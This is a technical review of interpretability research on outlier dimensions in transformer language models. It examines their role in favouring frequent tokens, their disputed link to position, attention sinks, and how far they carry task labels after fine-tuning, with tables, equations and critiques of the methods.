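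A slope above 1 can occur even if a model doesn't give common tokens too much probability, because Macocco and colleagues counted only the top-ranked token. If "the" has a 40% probability in each of 100 contexts and ranks first in all of them, it counts as 100 predictions, even though it should be the actual next token only about 40 times.

### "The" against "States" in Pythia-12b

The logit of a token is a sum over dimensions, so one can split it into the part from the outlier dimensions *O* and the part from all others:

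$$z_v = \underbrace{\sum_{j\in O} y_j\,U_{jv}}_{\text{outliers}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j\notin O} y_j\,U_{jv}}_{\text{other dimensions}}$$

When Pythia-12b predicts one of the common tokens that its 36 outlier dimensions favour, those dimensions contribute about as much to the token's logit as the other 5,084 combined.

Macocco and colleagues then asked how the model can still predict rarer words. The outliers might favour "the" only where it fits and count against it elsewhere, or they might always favour it, so that the other dimensions have to outweigh them. To find out which, the researchers chose tokens, such as "States", that the model predicts equally often with and without its outliers.

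In contexts where Pythia-12b predicts "States", the outliers still add about 5 to the logit of "the", roughly the same as in contexts where the model predicts a common token, but they add only a modest amount to the logit of "States". Suppose that this amount is 1. If the other dimensions added equally to both logits, "the" would lead by 4 and would be $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely as "States". Since the model predicts "States" in these contexts, the other dimensions must add over 4 more to its logit than to that of "the".

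The same pattern holds for other tokens in Pythia-12b and for Mistral-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-13b and Qwen-14b. In OLMo-2-13b the outliers lower the logits of both common and rare tokens, but lower those of common tokens less. This still makes common tokens more likely relative to rare ones, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits.

In OPT-13b and Gemma-9b, the contributions of the outliers nearly cancel, which explains why removing them changes so little. With only its four outliers left, OPT-13b gives the correct token a median surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability) of 10.5, close to the 10.8 that uniform guessing over its vocabulary would give. The near-cancellation thus leaves an almost flat distribution. The model still predicts "I" nearly every time (46,181 predictions), but "I" is only slightly more probable than the next most likely token.

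Macocco and colleagues conclude that in most of these models the outliers act like a constant term that favours frequent tokens. If so, the information about frequency is in the weights $U_{jv}$, which differ between common and rare tokens, not in the value $y_j$. By the earlier definitions, such a dimension counts as machinery rather than a feature.

The values of outlier dimensions vary somewhat across contexts, and in many of these dimensions they correlate with the frequency of the token the model goes on to predict. The outliers may therefore carry some information about the coming prediction in addition to their constant effect on it. Replacing each outlier with its mean value (mean-ablation) would separate the two, but Macocco and colleagues only set the outliers to zero. They also found the correlation in many non-outlier dimensions, though most show almost none.

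### Which weights produce the large values

Most of these outliers appear only in the last layer or shortly before it, so Macocco and colleagues looked for their source in the last MLP's down-projection and in the gain and bias of the final normalization.

The down-projection is a large matrix, which they broke down with a singular value decomposition. This method finds the directions in the residual stream to which the matrix can write most strongly. The researchers then marked the "spikes" in each direction, meaning coordinates more than three standard deviations from the average, and counted how many were outlier dimensions. They did the same for the gains and biases. The results for Pythia-12b were:

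| Weights | Spikes | Spikes that are outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, strongest direction | 7 | 4 |
| MLP, second strongest direction | 43 | 25 |
| Final LayerNorm gain | 52 | 16 |
| Final LayerNorm bias | 39 | 20 |

Only 36 of the model's 5,120 dimensions are outliers, so 43 randomly placed spikes would land on 0.3 of them on average. The overlap with the bias is especially relevant to the constant push idea, because the bias adds the same amount for every token.

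The sources of the outliers differ between models. In Llama-3-8b and OPT-13b the large values seem to come only from the MLP, and in StableLM-12b mainly from the gains. Five of the eight models use RMSNorm without a bias, so their outliers must have other sources. Macocco and colleagues identified where large weights and large values coincide, but did not change the weights to measure how much each one contributes.

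### How the push toward frequent tokens develops

Pythia's saved training versions show that the model favours common tokens before it has outlier dimensions to do so.

| Training step | Outliers | Accuracy, intact (%) | Accuracy, outliers removed (%) | Different tokens predicted, intact | Different tokens predicted, outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 667 | 671 |
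| 2,000 | 7 | 26.4 | 26.5 | 5,168 | 5,322 |
| 4,000 | 38 | 31.1 | 30.7 | 6,105 | 6,756 |
| 16,000 | 22 | 37.6 | 34.3 | 6,965 | 8,878 |
| 64,000 | 21 | 41.1 | 35.7 | 7,346 | 10,466 |
| 143,000 (final) | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 7,504 | 11,116 |

At step 500, the model predicts only 667 different tokens, and it predicts words such as "the", "that", "and" and "of" too often. Removing its single outlier changes almost nothing, so this early bias must come from other dimensions. Outliers become numerous around steps 3,000 to 4,000, and the damage from removing them then grows from 0.4 points to 8.7. The damage keeps growing even while the number of outliers falls from 38 to 21.

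Macocco and colleagues interpret this as specialization, in which the model first learns to predict common words by other means and later uses the outlier dimensions to do so, leaving the other dimensions free to respond to context. The table is consistent with this account, but it comes from one training run. OLMo-2-13b, the only other model in the study with suitable saved versions, already had its final pattern in the earliest of them.

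### Why removal has opposite effects in BERT and in decoders

Puccetti and colleagues also examined which words BERT predicts without its outliers, using 200,000 Wikipedia sentences with 15% of the tokens masked. BERT predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less often than it did with the outliers intact. It also predicted more nouns, punctuation, symbols and prepositions. Without its outliers, RoBERTa predicted the token that marks the end of a text much more often. Removing outliers has the opposite effect in most decoders.

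Macocco and colleagues noticed the conflict and suggested that it might come from the different type of model or the different criteria for outliers. The place of removal offers a more specific explanation. By the definition of a ratio, the ideal log-probability of token *v* in context *c* has two parts:

$$\ln P(v\mid c) = \ln f_v + \ln\frac{P(v\mid c)}{f_v}$$

A token's predicted probability is its overall frequency multiplied by a factor for how much the context raises or lowers it. Suppose that "the" makes up 5% of all tokens and a certain name 0.001%, and that a context makes "the" 4 times and the name 1,000 times as likely as usual. Their probabilities are then 20% and 1%, so the model ranks "the" first. If the model loses the frequency part, it ranks the name first, because 1,000 is greater than 4. If it loses the context part, it predicts "the" everywhere. Removing outlier dimensions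 can therefore shift predictions toward rarer or more common tokens, depending on which part it damages.

In most of the decoders, Macocco and colleagues removed a tendency to predict common tokens at the very end of the network, so token frequency had less influence on the predictions. Puccetti and colleagues zeroed dimensions at the end of each of BERT's 12 layers. This disrupts how the model extracts information from context, but the influence of token frequency has a separate source in BERT.

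In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) traced BERT's push toward common words to its output head, which follows the last layer and has its own LayerNorm. When they removed this LayerNorm's bias, rare words became more likely and common words less so. In BERT-base, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's average prediction and the word frequencies in its training data rose from 0.20 to 0.39, meaning the two matched less closely. Before the head adds the bias, its vectors are almost perpendicular to it, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08, so BERT seems to add most of the push toward common words in the head.

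This bias presumably stayed intact when Puccetti and colleagues zeroed the outliers at the end of each layer. If the head receives a damaged vector with less information about the context, its preference for common words has more influence on its predictions. This explanation is an inference from two separate experiments, which used different versions of BERT-base (only one distinguishes capital letters). One could test it by removing the head's bias together with the outliers, which should largely eliminate the drift toward common words if the explanation is right.

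The difference between encoders and decoders is not the whole explanation. StableLM-12b is a decoder, and Macocco and colleagues removed its outliers in the same place as in the other models, yet its predictions became less varied and more concentrated on common tokens. When only its outliers are kept, the correct token has a median surprisal of 27.8, compared with 11.4 when random dimensions are kept. The outliers must therefore strongly favor wrong tokens, and the other dimensions presumably offset this in the intact model. Removing the outliers would leave that offset in place, which could itself distort the predictions.

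### Frequency without outlier dimensions

A model can also favour common tokens without relying on outlier dimensions. GPT-2 has no per-token output bias, so the bias of its final LayerNorm is a natural place for a constant preference. This bias adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, equal to the dot product of the bias and the token's unembedding vector. In GPT-2 small, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.78 between these amounts and word frequency. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that GPT-2 tokens with long unembedding vectors, many of them rare, tend to have more negative dot products with the same bias, which lowers their logits.

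The importance of this bias depends on model size. Kobayashi and colleagues removed it from four GPT-2 models and measured the divergence from the corpus frequencies and the perplexity:

| GPT-2 model | Divergence, intact | Divergence, bias removed | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
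| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

All four intact models match the corpus frequencies equally well, but the larger ones do almost as well without this bias, so most of their frequency preference must come from other weights. The same may be true of OPT-13b and Gemma-9b, whose top predictions follow word frequency about as closely as those of the other decoders even though their outliers contribute almost nothing.

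### Token-frequency neurons

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found single neurons that move predictions toward or away from the unigram distribution. A neuron here is one entry of the expanded vector inside an MLP block. For each token, the down-projection multiplies the neuron's activation by a fixed output vector and adds the result to the residual stream. A neuron can therefore write to many dimensions, including outlier dimensions that many other neurons can also write to.

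The researchers began with Pythia-410M and its public training data. They found that the less certain the model is, the closer its prediction comes to the unigram distribution. They then described token frequency as a direction in the space of logits, with one entry per vocabulary token:

$$v_i = \ln f_i - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_k \ln f_k$$

where |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. They mean-ablated each last-layer neuron and measured how much the loss changed. Then they repeated the measurement while holding the logits fixed along the frequency direction. If a neuron acts mainly through this direction, its effect should shrink in the second measurement. For some neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B, it shrank by about 60%.

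One such neuron in Pythia-410M, number 417 in layer 23, brings the prediction closer to the unigram distribution when its activation rises. It does this by lowering the logits of common tokens, not raising them as one would expect. Stolfo and colleagues infer that this works because the model on average gives common tokens more probability than their frequency justifies.

These neurons differ from the outliers of most decoders in how they depend on context. Since mean-ablating them changes the loss, the model must use the variation in their activations. When Pythia-410M processed a 100-token passage twice in a row, four of the six token-frequency neurons examined became much more active during the repetition. The outliers in Pythia-12b, by contrast, push toward "the" by a similar amount whether or not it is the right word.

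Outlier dimensions and token-frequency neurons could belong to one mechanism, in which the dimensions supply a steady preference for common tokens and the neurons adjust it to the context. Macocco and colleagues suggest a possible connection but leave it to future work. Checking whether the output vectors of token-frequency neurons have their largest entries at outlier dimensions would test this directly. The existing results aren't enough for this test, because Stolfo and colleagues found the neurons in models with at most about a billion parameters, while the smallest model Macocco and colleagues studied has seven billion.

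Rare tokens may depend on a less concentrated mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, who found that specialization for rare tokens in Pythia and GPT-2 is spread over many neurons. In Pythia-12b, a few dozen dimensions can supply much of the logit of "the", while the evidence for "States" comes mostly from the thousands of other dimensions.

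## Position in outlier dimensions

Besides token frequency, outlier dimensions may encode a token's position in the text, as Luo and colleagues proposed for BERT and RoBERTa. A dimension's value could vary with position, differing between the 5th, 50th and 500th tokens, or it could only distinguish the first token from the rest.

### From the positional embeddings to later layers

Luo and colleagues ran sentences from film reviews and Quora questions through BERT-base and RoBERTa-base and collected about 3.6 million token vectors from each model. In BERT-base, dimension 557, the one they clipped, has the smallest value in nearly all vectors. In RoBERTa-base, dimension 588 has the largest value in every vector, and dimension 77 has the smallest in 88%.

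The same dimensions also stand out in the models' positional embeddings. BERT's input vector is the sum of a token embedding, a positional embedding and a segment embedding, which identifies which of two input texts the token belongs to. Dimension 557 is an extreme minimum in the first positional embedding, but it does not stand out in the other positional embeddings, the token embeddings or the segment embeddings. In RoBERTa, dimensions 77 and 588 stand out in the fourth positional embedding, and dimension 588 is the largest entry in 99.8% of the positional embeddings from the fourth onward.

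Luo and colleagues suggest that LayerNorm then spreads the pattern to all tokens. In each of BERT's first ten layers, dimension 557 has one of the six largest gains in the LayerNorm after the attention block. All tokens share these gains, so every token's value in dimension 557 grows, and the residual connections carry it to later layers.

This account explains how a dimension can become large everywhere, but not how it would still encode position. LayerNorm processes each token separately, so it can't copy the first token's value to the others. It can only enlarge the value each token already has or add the same bias to every token, which gives no information about position. The count for RoBERTa has a similar problem. If dimension 588 is the largest entry at nearly every position, its rank does not distinguish one position from another, and only differences in its value could.

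BERT-large also fits the account poorly. Its outlier is dimension 896 in the first ten layers, 678 from layer 10 to 17, and then 122 and 928. Residual connections would keep a value from the input at the same index, so the later outliers must become large inside the network.

### A linear probe for position

To test the link to position, Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe for each layer on film-review sentences. The probe has a weight for each of the 768 dimensions and 300 possible positions, and it predicts the position *p* with the highest score:

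$$s_p = \sum_{i=1}^{768} W_{ip}\,v_i$$

In the three lowest layers it is almost always right. Its accuracy falls in higher layers, more so in BERT than in RoBERTa.

Earlier work had ranked dimensions by the size of their probe weights. Luo and colleagues objected that a large weight contributes little if the value it multiplies is close to zero, so they measured a dimension's contribution as the size of the product:

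$$c(i) = |w_i\,v_i|$$

By this measure, dimension 557 contributes most in every layer of BERT. Dimensions 588 and 77 contribute most in RoBERTa, with 588 always first.

However, this measure favours large values whether or not they are informative. Suppose one dimension is −10 on every token and has a weight of −0.3, while another varies between −1 and 1 and has a weight of 2. The constant dimension contributes 3 and the varying one at most 2, although only the varying one can help distinguish positions.

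The lack of a bias term could also lead the probe to put weight on a nearly constant dimension. Early positions are more common than late ones, because every text has a first token but only long texts have a fortieth, so a good classifier should give early positions higher scores by default. A bias term would normally do this. Without one, the probe can multiply a nearly constant dimension by a different weight for each position, which gives each position its own nearly fixed score. Luo and colleagues write that the outlier values "show little variance across vectors".

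The measure also seems to reflect mainly size, because the outliers remain the top contributors in the upper layers, where the probe can no longer predict position well. A better test would subtract each dimension's mean before training the probe, then compare its accuracy with and without the outlier dimensions. Even if accuracy were lower without them, this would not show that BERT uses the position information in them.

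### RoBERTa without positional embeddings

Luo and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from two RoBERTa-base models they trained from scratch on English Wikipedia for 200,000 steps, with the same settings except that one had no positional embeddings. In the ordinary model, dimension 81 had the largest value in 82.6% of vectors. The model without positional embeddings had no such outlier, so Luo and colleagues concluded that outliers are tied directly to positional information.

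But the two models differ in much more than their knowledge of position. The ordinary model reached a perplexity of 4.3, while the one without positions reached only 354. Without positions, an encoder treats a text as an unordered collection of words, so each word gets the same vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". Any two mask tokens in a text also have identical vectors in every layer, so the model has to make the same prediction for both.

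The model without positional embeddings may therefore have no outliers because it learned so little. In Kovaleva and colleagues' BERT-medium, outliers began to form at about the time the loss started to fall, so a model whose loss stays high for any reason might never reach that stage. Comparing the model without positional embeddings to an early checkpoint of the ordinary model, from when its perplexity was also near 354, would help show whether the outliers are absent because of the missing embeddings or because of the poor learning.

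The experiment also can't separate positional information from the vectors that deliver it. A model can receive positions without any positional embedding in the residual stream. LLaMA uses rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys so that the score for a query at position *i* and a key at position *j* depends on the distance between them:

$$q_i\,R_{\Theta,\,j-i}\,k_j^\top$$

LLaMA2 nevertheless has outlier dimensions, so they can form without learned position vectors.

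### Whether BERT's outliers have two sources

Puccetti and colleagues, who had linked outliers to token frequency, replied that both this explanation and the positional one may be partly right. They expected positional embeddings to matter most in early layers. In BERT-base, dimensions 381 and 308 matter most at different depths, and they took this as a sign that two mechanisms may be involved.

The layer where removing a dimension does the most harm shows where the network depends on it, but not where its values come from. RoBERTa's two outliers, dimensions 77 and 588, matter in different layers, yet both stand out in the positional embeddings. For BERT, the two studies also examine different dimensions.

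Position and frequency are also hard to separate in BERT, because a large value at the first position could reflect the position itself or the special token that always appears there. They are easier to separate in decoders such as GPT-2, where almost any token can come first.

### First tokens and periods

Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the values of the highest-variance dimension in each layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet for 10,000 Wikipedia tokens. They used different colours for tokens in the first position, periods, and all other tokens. In many layers the values form two clusters, one of which consists of first-position tokens or of periods. The same dimension often shows this pattern in several consecutive layers.

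In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, tokens at position 0 in different texts have an average cosine similarity above 0.99. For tokens at other positions, the average is 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa. RoBERTa's inputs start with a special token, which may explain part of its result.

Timkey and van Schijndel describe a strong correlation with absolute position, but these comparisons only separate position 0 from the rest. That is much less than a full position code. In a text of 128 tokens, knowing a token's exact position removes ln 128, or about 4.85 nats, of uncertainty. A perfect signal for "first token or not" carries

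$$-\tfrac{1}{128}\ln\tfrac{1}{128}-\tfrac{127}{128}\ln\tfrac{127}{128}\approx 0.046$$

nats, or about 1% of that amount.

The response to periods isn't a position code either, because a period can occur almost anywhere. Periods are very common and separate sentences, so these plots are consistent with a signal for frequency or for delimiters.

### GPT-2's learned positions

In GPT-2, the first-token signal does come from position. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced it in the 124-million-parameter model. (An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention although its content seems to matter little.) They passed each learned position vector $p_i$ through the MLP of the first layer and added the result to the vector itself:

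$$\mathrm{EPE}_i = \mathrm{MLP}^{(1)}(p_i) + p_i$$

They call this the effective positional encoding. For the first position, it has extreme values in dimensions 138, 378 and 447, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The calculation uses no word, so the position vector alone can produce these values.

In a real input, the MLP receives the sum of a word embedding and a position embedding, after attention and normalization. The shortcut is a good but inexact match for what position 1 adds to the output of the whole first layer. Ran-Milo and colleagues found a median cosine similarity of 0.76 between the two.

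They then used interventions to separate the effect of a word from the effect of its position, on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code. In layers 4 to 11, they measured the average share of attention from tokens in the second half of a text that went to the first token.

| Intervention | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
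| Set the first token's word embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Give the first token the second position vector | 0.017 |
| Swap the effective encodings of positions 1 and 2 after the first MLP | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position vectors of positions 1 and 2 after the first MLP | 0.557 |

The word hardly matters, but changing the position vector almost removes the effect. The two swaps also show that later layers respond to the signal the first MLP produces, and hardly at all to the raw position vector. The swaps measure attention, not the size of the outlier values. But the outlier dimensions do carry part of the signal, because attention to the first token fell to 0.367 when Ran-Milo and colleagues zeroed the key weights applied to dimensions 138, 378 and 447, compared with 0.563 when they zeroed three random sets of key weights.

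GPT-2 also encodes position in a graded way, but across many directions. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) averaged GPT-2's hidden states at each position and plotted them along six principal components, the directions in which they vary most. The positions formed a helix visible in every pair of components. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-2's learned position embeddings give attention both a wave-like preference and one that changes linearly with distance.

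*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes that a 20-dimensional positional component can be easy to decode from the outputs of attention heads even if it accounts for little of their variance. High probe accuracy is therefore no reason to expect that position is encoded in the largest coordinates.

### First tokens in models with rotary embeddings

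Rotary models have no position vector that could mark the first token, yet their first tokens also have huge values. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether these values depend on position by repeating one random token throughout the input. The table gives the percentage of heads in which the first token receives, on average, more than 30% of the attention.

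| Model | Position method | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | learned vectors | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | rotary | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | rotary | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | rotary | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0.0 |

The zeros do not mean that the first token has lost its large values. Gu and colleagues prove that in a rotary model all copies of the repeated token have the same hidden state, so they all have massive activations and the attention spreads among them. Rotary embeddings change the attention weights $a_j$ but not the values being averaged. If every token has the same value *v*, the weights make no difference:

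$$\sum_j a_j v = v\sum_j a_j = v$$

The first token can attend only to itself, so it also receives *v*. Every later copy therefore goes through the same computation as the first.

In these models, the tenth copy of a token also has the large values if only identical tokens come before it, so the values don't encode the position number or even reliably mark the first token. Attention over identical tokens returns the token's own value vector, just as it does for an ordinary first token. In GPT-2, each copy has its own position vector, so the first copy remains distinct.

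### Graded position without position vectors

A decoder can also build a graded code without any positional embeddings. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) reported that encoders need these embeddings to locate tokens, while decoders can rely on the causal mask. For example, if a head spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens, and the first token supplies a value of 1 while all others supply 0, the token at position *t* receives 1/*t*, which shrinks as *t* grows and identifies the position.

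Position vectors or rotary embeddings still help. In a comparison on 16 billion tokens, *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) found that a rotary model had a lower loss throughout training than one without positional embeddings. But a decoder without positional embeddings can learn word order, so it is a fairer test of Luo and colleagues' claim than their RoBERTa. If it reached a normal loss and still had outlier dimensions, positional embeddings could not be their general cause.

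Some single dimensions encode position through values that rise or fall steadily along the sequence. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, looked for such dimensions by averaging hidden states over 2,000 random strings of 1,000 tokens. They found them in most layers of the decoders they tested, with or without positional embeddings, and traced them mainly to the causal mask. One example is dimension 213 in Mistral-7B.

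Mistral-7B also uses dimension 213. In a task where the model had to look up a value in a list of key-value pairs, Yu and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from this dimension at one pair, and attention to that pair increased greatly.

Yu and colleagues chose these dimensions because their values change steadily with position, not because they are large. They also discarded the first 30 tokens of each string, because the values there are often huge and would have hidden the gradual trend. Their results therefore show that a single dimension can encode position as a gradually changing value, but not that outlier dimensions do this.

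## Task information after fine-tuning

A model can learn about token frequency and position during pre-training, because both are properties of ordinary text. Fine-tuning adds a label that the model has to predict. Rudman and colleagues tested whether outlier dimensions carry this label. They fine-tuned four encoders (BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) and four decoders (GPT-2 and the Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). They trained each model separately on five binary GLUE tasks (SST-2, QNLI, QQP, MRPC and RTE) with four random seeds per task, which produced 160 fine-tuned models.

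### How fine-tuning changes the outliers

Under Rudman and colleagues' variance rule, some dimensions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa are outliers after all 20 fine-tuning runs, regardless of task or seed. The Pythia models are less consistent, and in the two smaller ones no dimension is an outlier in more than 70% of runs. The four most common outlier dimensions have the same indices in BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT.

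The index may persist while the values change a great deal. The table gives the average variance of each model's highest-variance dimension.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.10 | 4.87 |
| ALBERT | 3.74 | 9.30 |
| DistilBERT | 0.04 | 4.68 |
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 13.45 |
| GPT-2 | 619.18 | 3,511.82 |
| Pythia-70M | 13.49 | 61.54 |
| Pythia-160M | 32.71 | 9.85 |
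| Pythia-410M | 12.15 | 6.48 |

GPT-2's top dimension already varied strongly from sentence to sentence, and fine-tuning made its variance almost six times as large. RoBERTa's top dimension hardly varied before fine-tuning, so nearly all its later variation must be new.

### A classifier with one dimension

To test for the label, Rudman and colleagues tried to do each task with a single number per sentence:

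1. Take the sentence embeddings of 500 training examples from the fine-tuned model. Find the dimension with the highest variance, ρ, and compute its mean, $\mu_\rho$.
2. Try every threshold $\mu_\rho+\epsilon$, with ε running from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5.
3. For each threshold, give a sentence the label 1 if its value in dimension ρ exceeds the threshold, and the label 0 otherwise.
4. If this is wrong more than half the time on the training data, reverse the two labels.
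5. Keep the threshold and direction with the highest training accuracy, and apply them to held-out data.

Suppose there are six training reviews. The unfavourable ones have values of 2, 4 and 9 in dimension ρ, and the favourable ones have 12, 15 and 30. The mean is 12. A threshold at the mean gets five right, because the review at 12 does not exceed it. Adding any ε from −3 to −0.5 to the mean gets all six right. Suppose the search picks −2, so the threshold is 10. Four new reviews have values of 5 and 11 (unfavourable) and 14 and 26 (favourable). The rule mislabels the one at 11 and scores 75%.

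The next table shows the accuracy of the full fine-tuned model, followed by that of the one-dimension rule.

| Model | SST-2 | QNLI | QQP | MRPC | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.9 / 77.6 | 90.1 / 69.7 | 90.1 / 68.3 | 84.8 / 76.0 | 61.0 / 55.6 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 / 84.3 | 91.3 / 88.2 | 90.0 / 85.4 | 87.0 / 79.7 | 66.7 / 63.1 |
| DistilBERT | 90.1 / 54.4 | 86.5 / 66.1 | 89.1 / 71.7 | 81.6 / 75.1 | 55.1 / 52.4 |
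| RoBERTa | 94.4 / 63.9 | 92.8 / 59.7 | 91.0 / 81.5 | 86.2 / 80.7 | 76.6 / 70.3 |
| GPT-2 | 91.8 / 91.7 | 87.8 / 85.9 | 89.4 / 86.9 | 78.9 / 74.1 | 61.6 / 59.7 |
| Pythia-70M | 87.3 / 72.6 | 80.1 / 62.9 | 86.9 / 70.9 | 70.7 / 68.8 | 55.1 / 54.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 89.3 / 86.6 | 85.4 / 82.9 | 89.1 / 85.8 | 74.7 / 68.3 | 61.8 / 50.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 94.5 / 92.2 | 91.4 / 91.4 | 85.9 / 80.5 | 79.7 / 63.3 | 71.9 / 47.7 |

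With only one coordinate, GPT-2 scores 91.69% on SST-2, compared with 91.77% for the whole model. The same restriction lowers BERT's score on QNLI from 90.11% to 69.69%. Rudman and colleagues conclude that the top outlier holds enough task information in GPT-2, ALBERT, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but too little in the other four models. They don't know why. The type of model doesn't explain the split, which separates ALBERT from BERT, though both are encoders, and Pythia-160M from Pythia-70M, though they share a design.

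The reported losses are relative to the full model's accuracy, which makes the failures look milder than they are. BERT's loss on QNLI is 22.66% by that measure, but guessing gets half the answers right, so the rule loses about half of BERT's gain over guessing. On QQP, answering "no" every time scores about 63%, and the rule using BERT's top dimension scores only five points higher.

The accuracies in the Pythia-410M row may also be imprecise. They are all multiples of 1/128, up to rounding, so the test may have used only 128 examples. If so, a single example changes accuracy by 0.8 points, and the true accuracies on QNLI could differ by a few points even though the measured ones match exactly.

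### Why variance and accuracy go together

Rudman and colleagues then ran the same search on every dimension. In BERT, the dimension with the fifth-largest variance performs QNLI with a relative loss of only 0.56%, although the dimension with the largest variance fails. For most models and tasks, a dimension's accuracy rises strongly with its variance. On average, the best dimension is at the 99th percentile of variance in GPT-2 and the 97th in BERT, but only the 58th in Pythia-70M.

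Part of this correlation follows from what variance is. If a share *p* of the sentences belongs to one class, the variance of dimension *j* is

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_j)=s_j^2+p(1-p)\,\delta_j^2$$

where $\delta_j$ is the distance between the two class means and $s_j$ is the standard deviation within each class, assumed equal. With normal distributions and equally common classes, the best threshold lies halfway between the means, and its accuracy is $\Phi(\delta_j/2s_j)$, where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value.

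| Within-class deviation | Distance between class means | Variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 69% |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 98% |
| 3 | 1 | 9.25 | 57% |

If dimensions vary by similar amounts within classes, moving the classes further apart along one dimension raises both its variance and the accuracy of predicting the label from it. Fine-tuning can therefore turn a dimension into an outlier by storing the label there, which would help explain why BERT has so many more outliers after fine-tuning. A dimension can also vary for reasons unrelated to the label, as in the last row, and BERT's top dimension on QNLI fits that case.

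The search may strengthen the correlation. Its steps of 0.5 suit a dimension with a standard deviation of 2, but for one with a standard deviation of 0.1, the thresholds on either side of the mean are five standard deviations away, so the mean is effectively the only choice. Scaling the steps to each dimension would remove this disadvantage.

RTE and MRPC are exceptions, with little or no correlation in some models. In the smaller Pythia models, the full network barely learns MRPC, so there is little label information to find. In seven cases the best dimension beats the whole model, for example by 4.54% for Pythia-410M on QQP and 4.09% for RoBERTa on RTE. Five of the seven are on RTE, which has only 277 validation examples. Rudman and colleagues appear to have picked the best of several hundred dimensions by its score on the same data, so luck could account for much of the advantage.

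### Where fine-tuning puts the label

GPT-2's three strongest outlier dimensions are the same before and after fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning encodes the label in the dimensions that already vary most. This may happen because fine-tuning starts with a randomly weighted classifier on top of the model. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, dimension *j* contributes $w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j)$ to the variance of a logit, so the dimensions with the largest variance dominate the first predictions and the corrections that follow.

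*IsoBN* (Zhou, Lin and Ren, 2020) reported something similar in BERT and RoBERTa. The direction in which the sentence embeddings vary most accounted for over 90% of the variance of the logits throughout fine-tuning. The classifier's weights hardly changed. For RoBERTa on CoLA, their cosine similarity with the random starting weights was 0.9997, measured within the ten directions of largest variance. If the classifier barely changes, most of the separation between classes must come from changes in the layers below it.

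But a direction can run through many coordinates at once. Before fine-tuning, Zhou and colleagues found large groups of dimensions in BERT whose values rise and fall together, and in RoBERTa usually one very large group. The label could be spread in the same way. With *y* = ±1 for the two classes, a direction *u* of length 1 and random noise *n*, a sentence embedding would be

$$x = m + a\,y\,u + n$$

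where *m* is the overall mean and *a* is the strength of the label signal. Take 768 dimensions, an equal component of $1/\sqrt{768}\approx 0.036$ in each, and *a* = 60. The class means are then about 4.3 apart in every coordinate. With noise of standard deviation 1, any one of the 768 coordinates classifies about 98% of sentences correctly. If one component of *u* were slightly larger than the rest, that coordinate would have the highest variance and the best accuracy, while holding only a tiny part of the signal.

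*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) describes an extreme form of such spreading, called neural collapse, in classifiers after very long training. The last-layer vectors of each class converge to their mean, and the classifier's weights align with these means. With two classes, every sentence ends up at one of two points, and any coordinate in which the points differ separates the classes perfectly. Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned for only two to five passes over the data, so their models may have collapsed only partly.

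Both accounts may hold, for different models. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2's top dimension had a variance of 619, while BERT's had a variance of 0.10 and shares its task information with several other dimensions. One missing control is to run the threshold search on the pre-trained models, to see how much label information they already contain. Another is to remove the top dimensions and search along random directions. If random directions worked nearly as well, the label information would be spread widely across dimensions.

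### Whether the classifier uses the dimension

Rudman and colleagues write that the value in a single outlier dimension "drives downstream model decisions". Their experiments show that the value predicts the label, which is a finding about information. A two-class linear classifier decides by the sign of

$$z_1-z_0=\sum_{j}(w_{1j}-w_{0j})\,x_j+b_1-b_0$$

A threshold can work perfectly on dimension ρ even if $w_{1\rho}$ and $w_{0\rho}$ are equal, in which case the classifier ignores that dimension.

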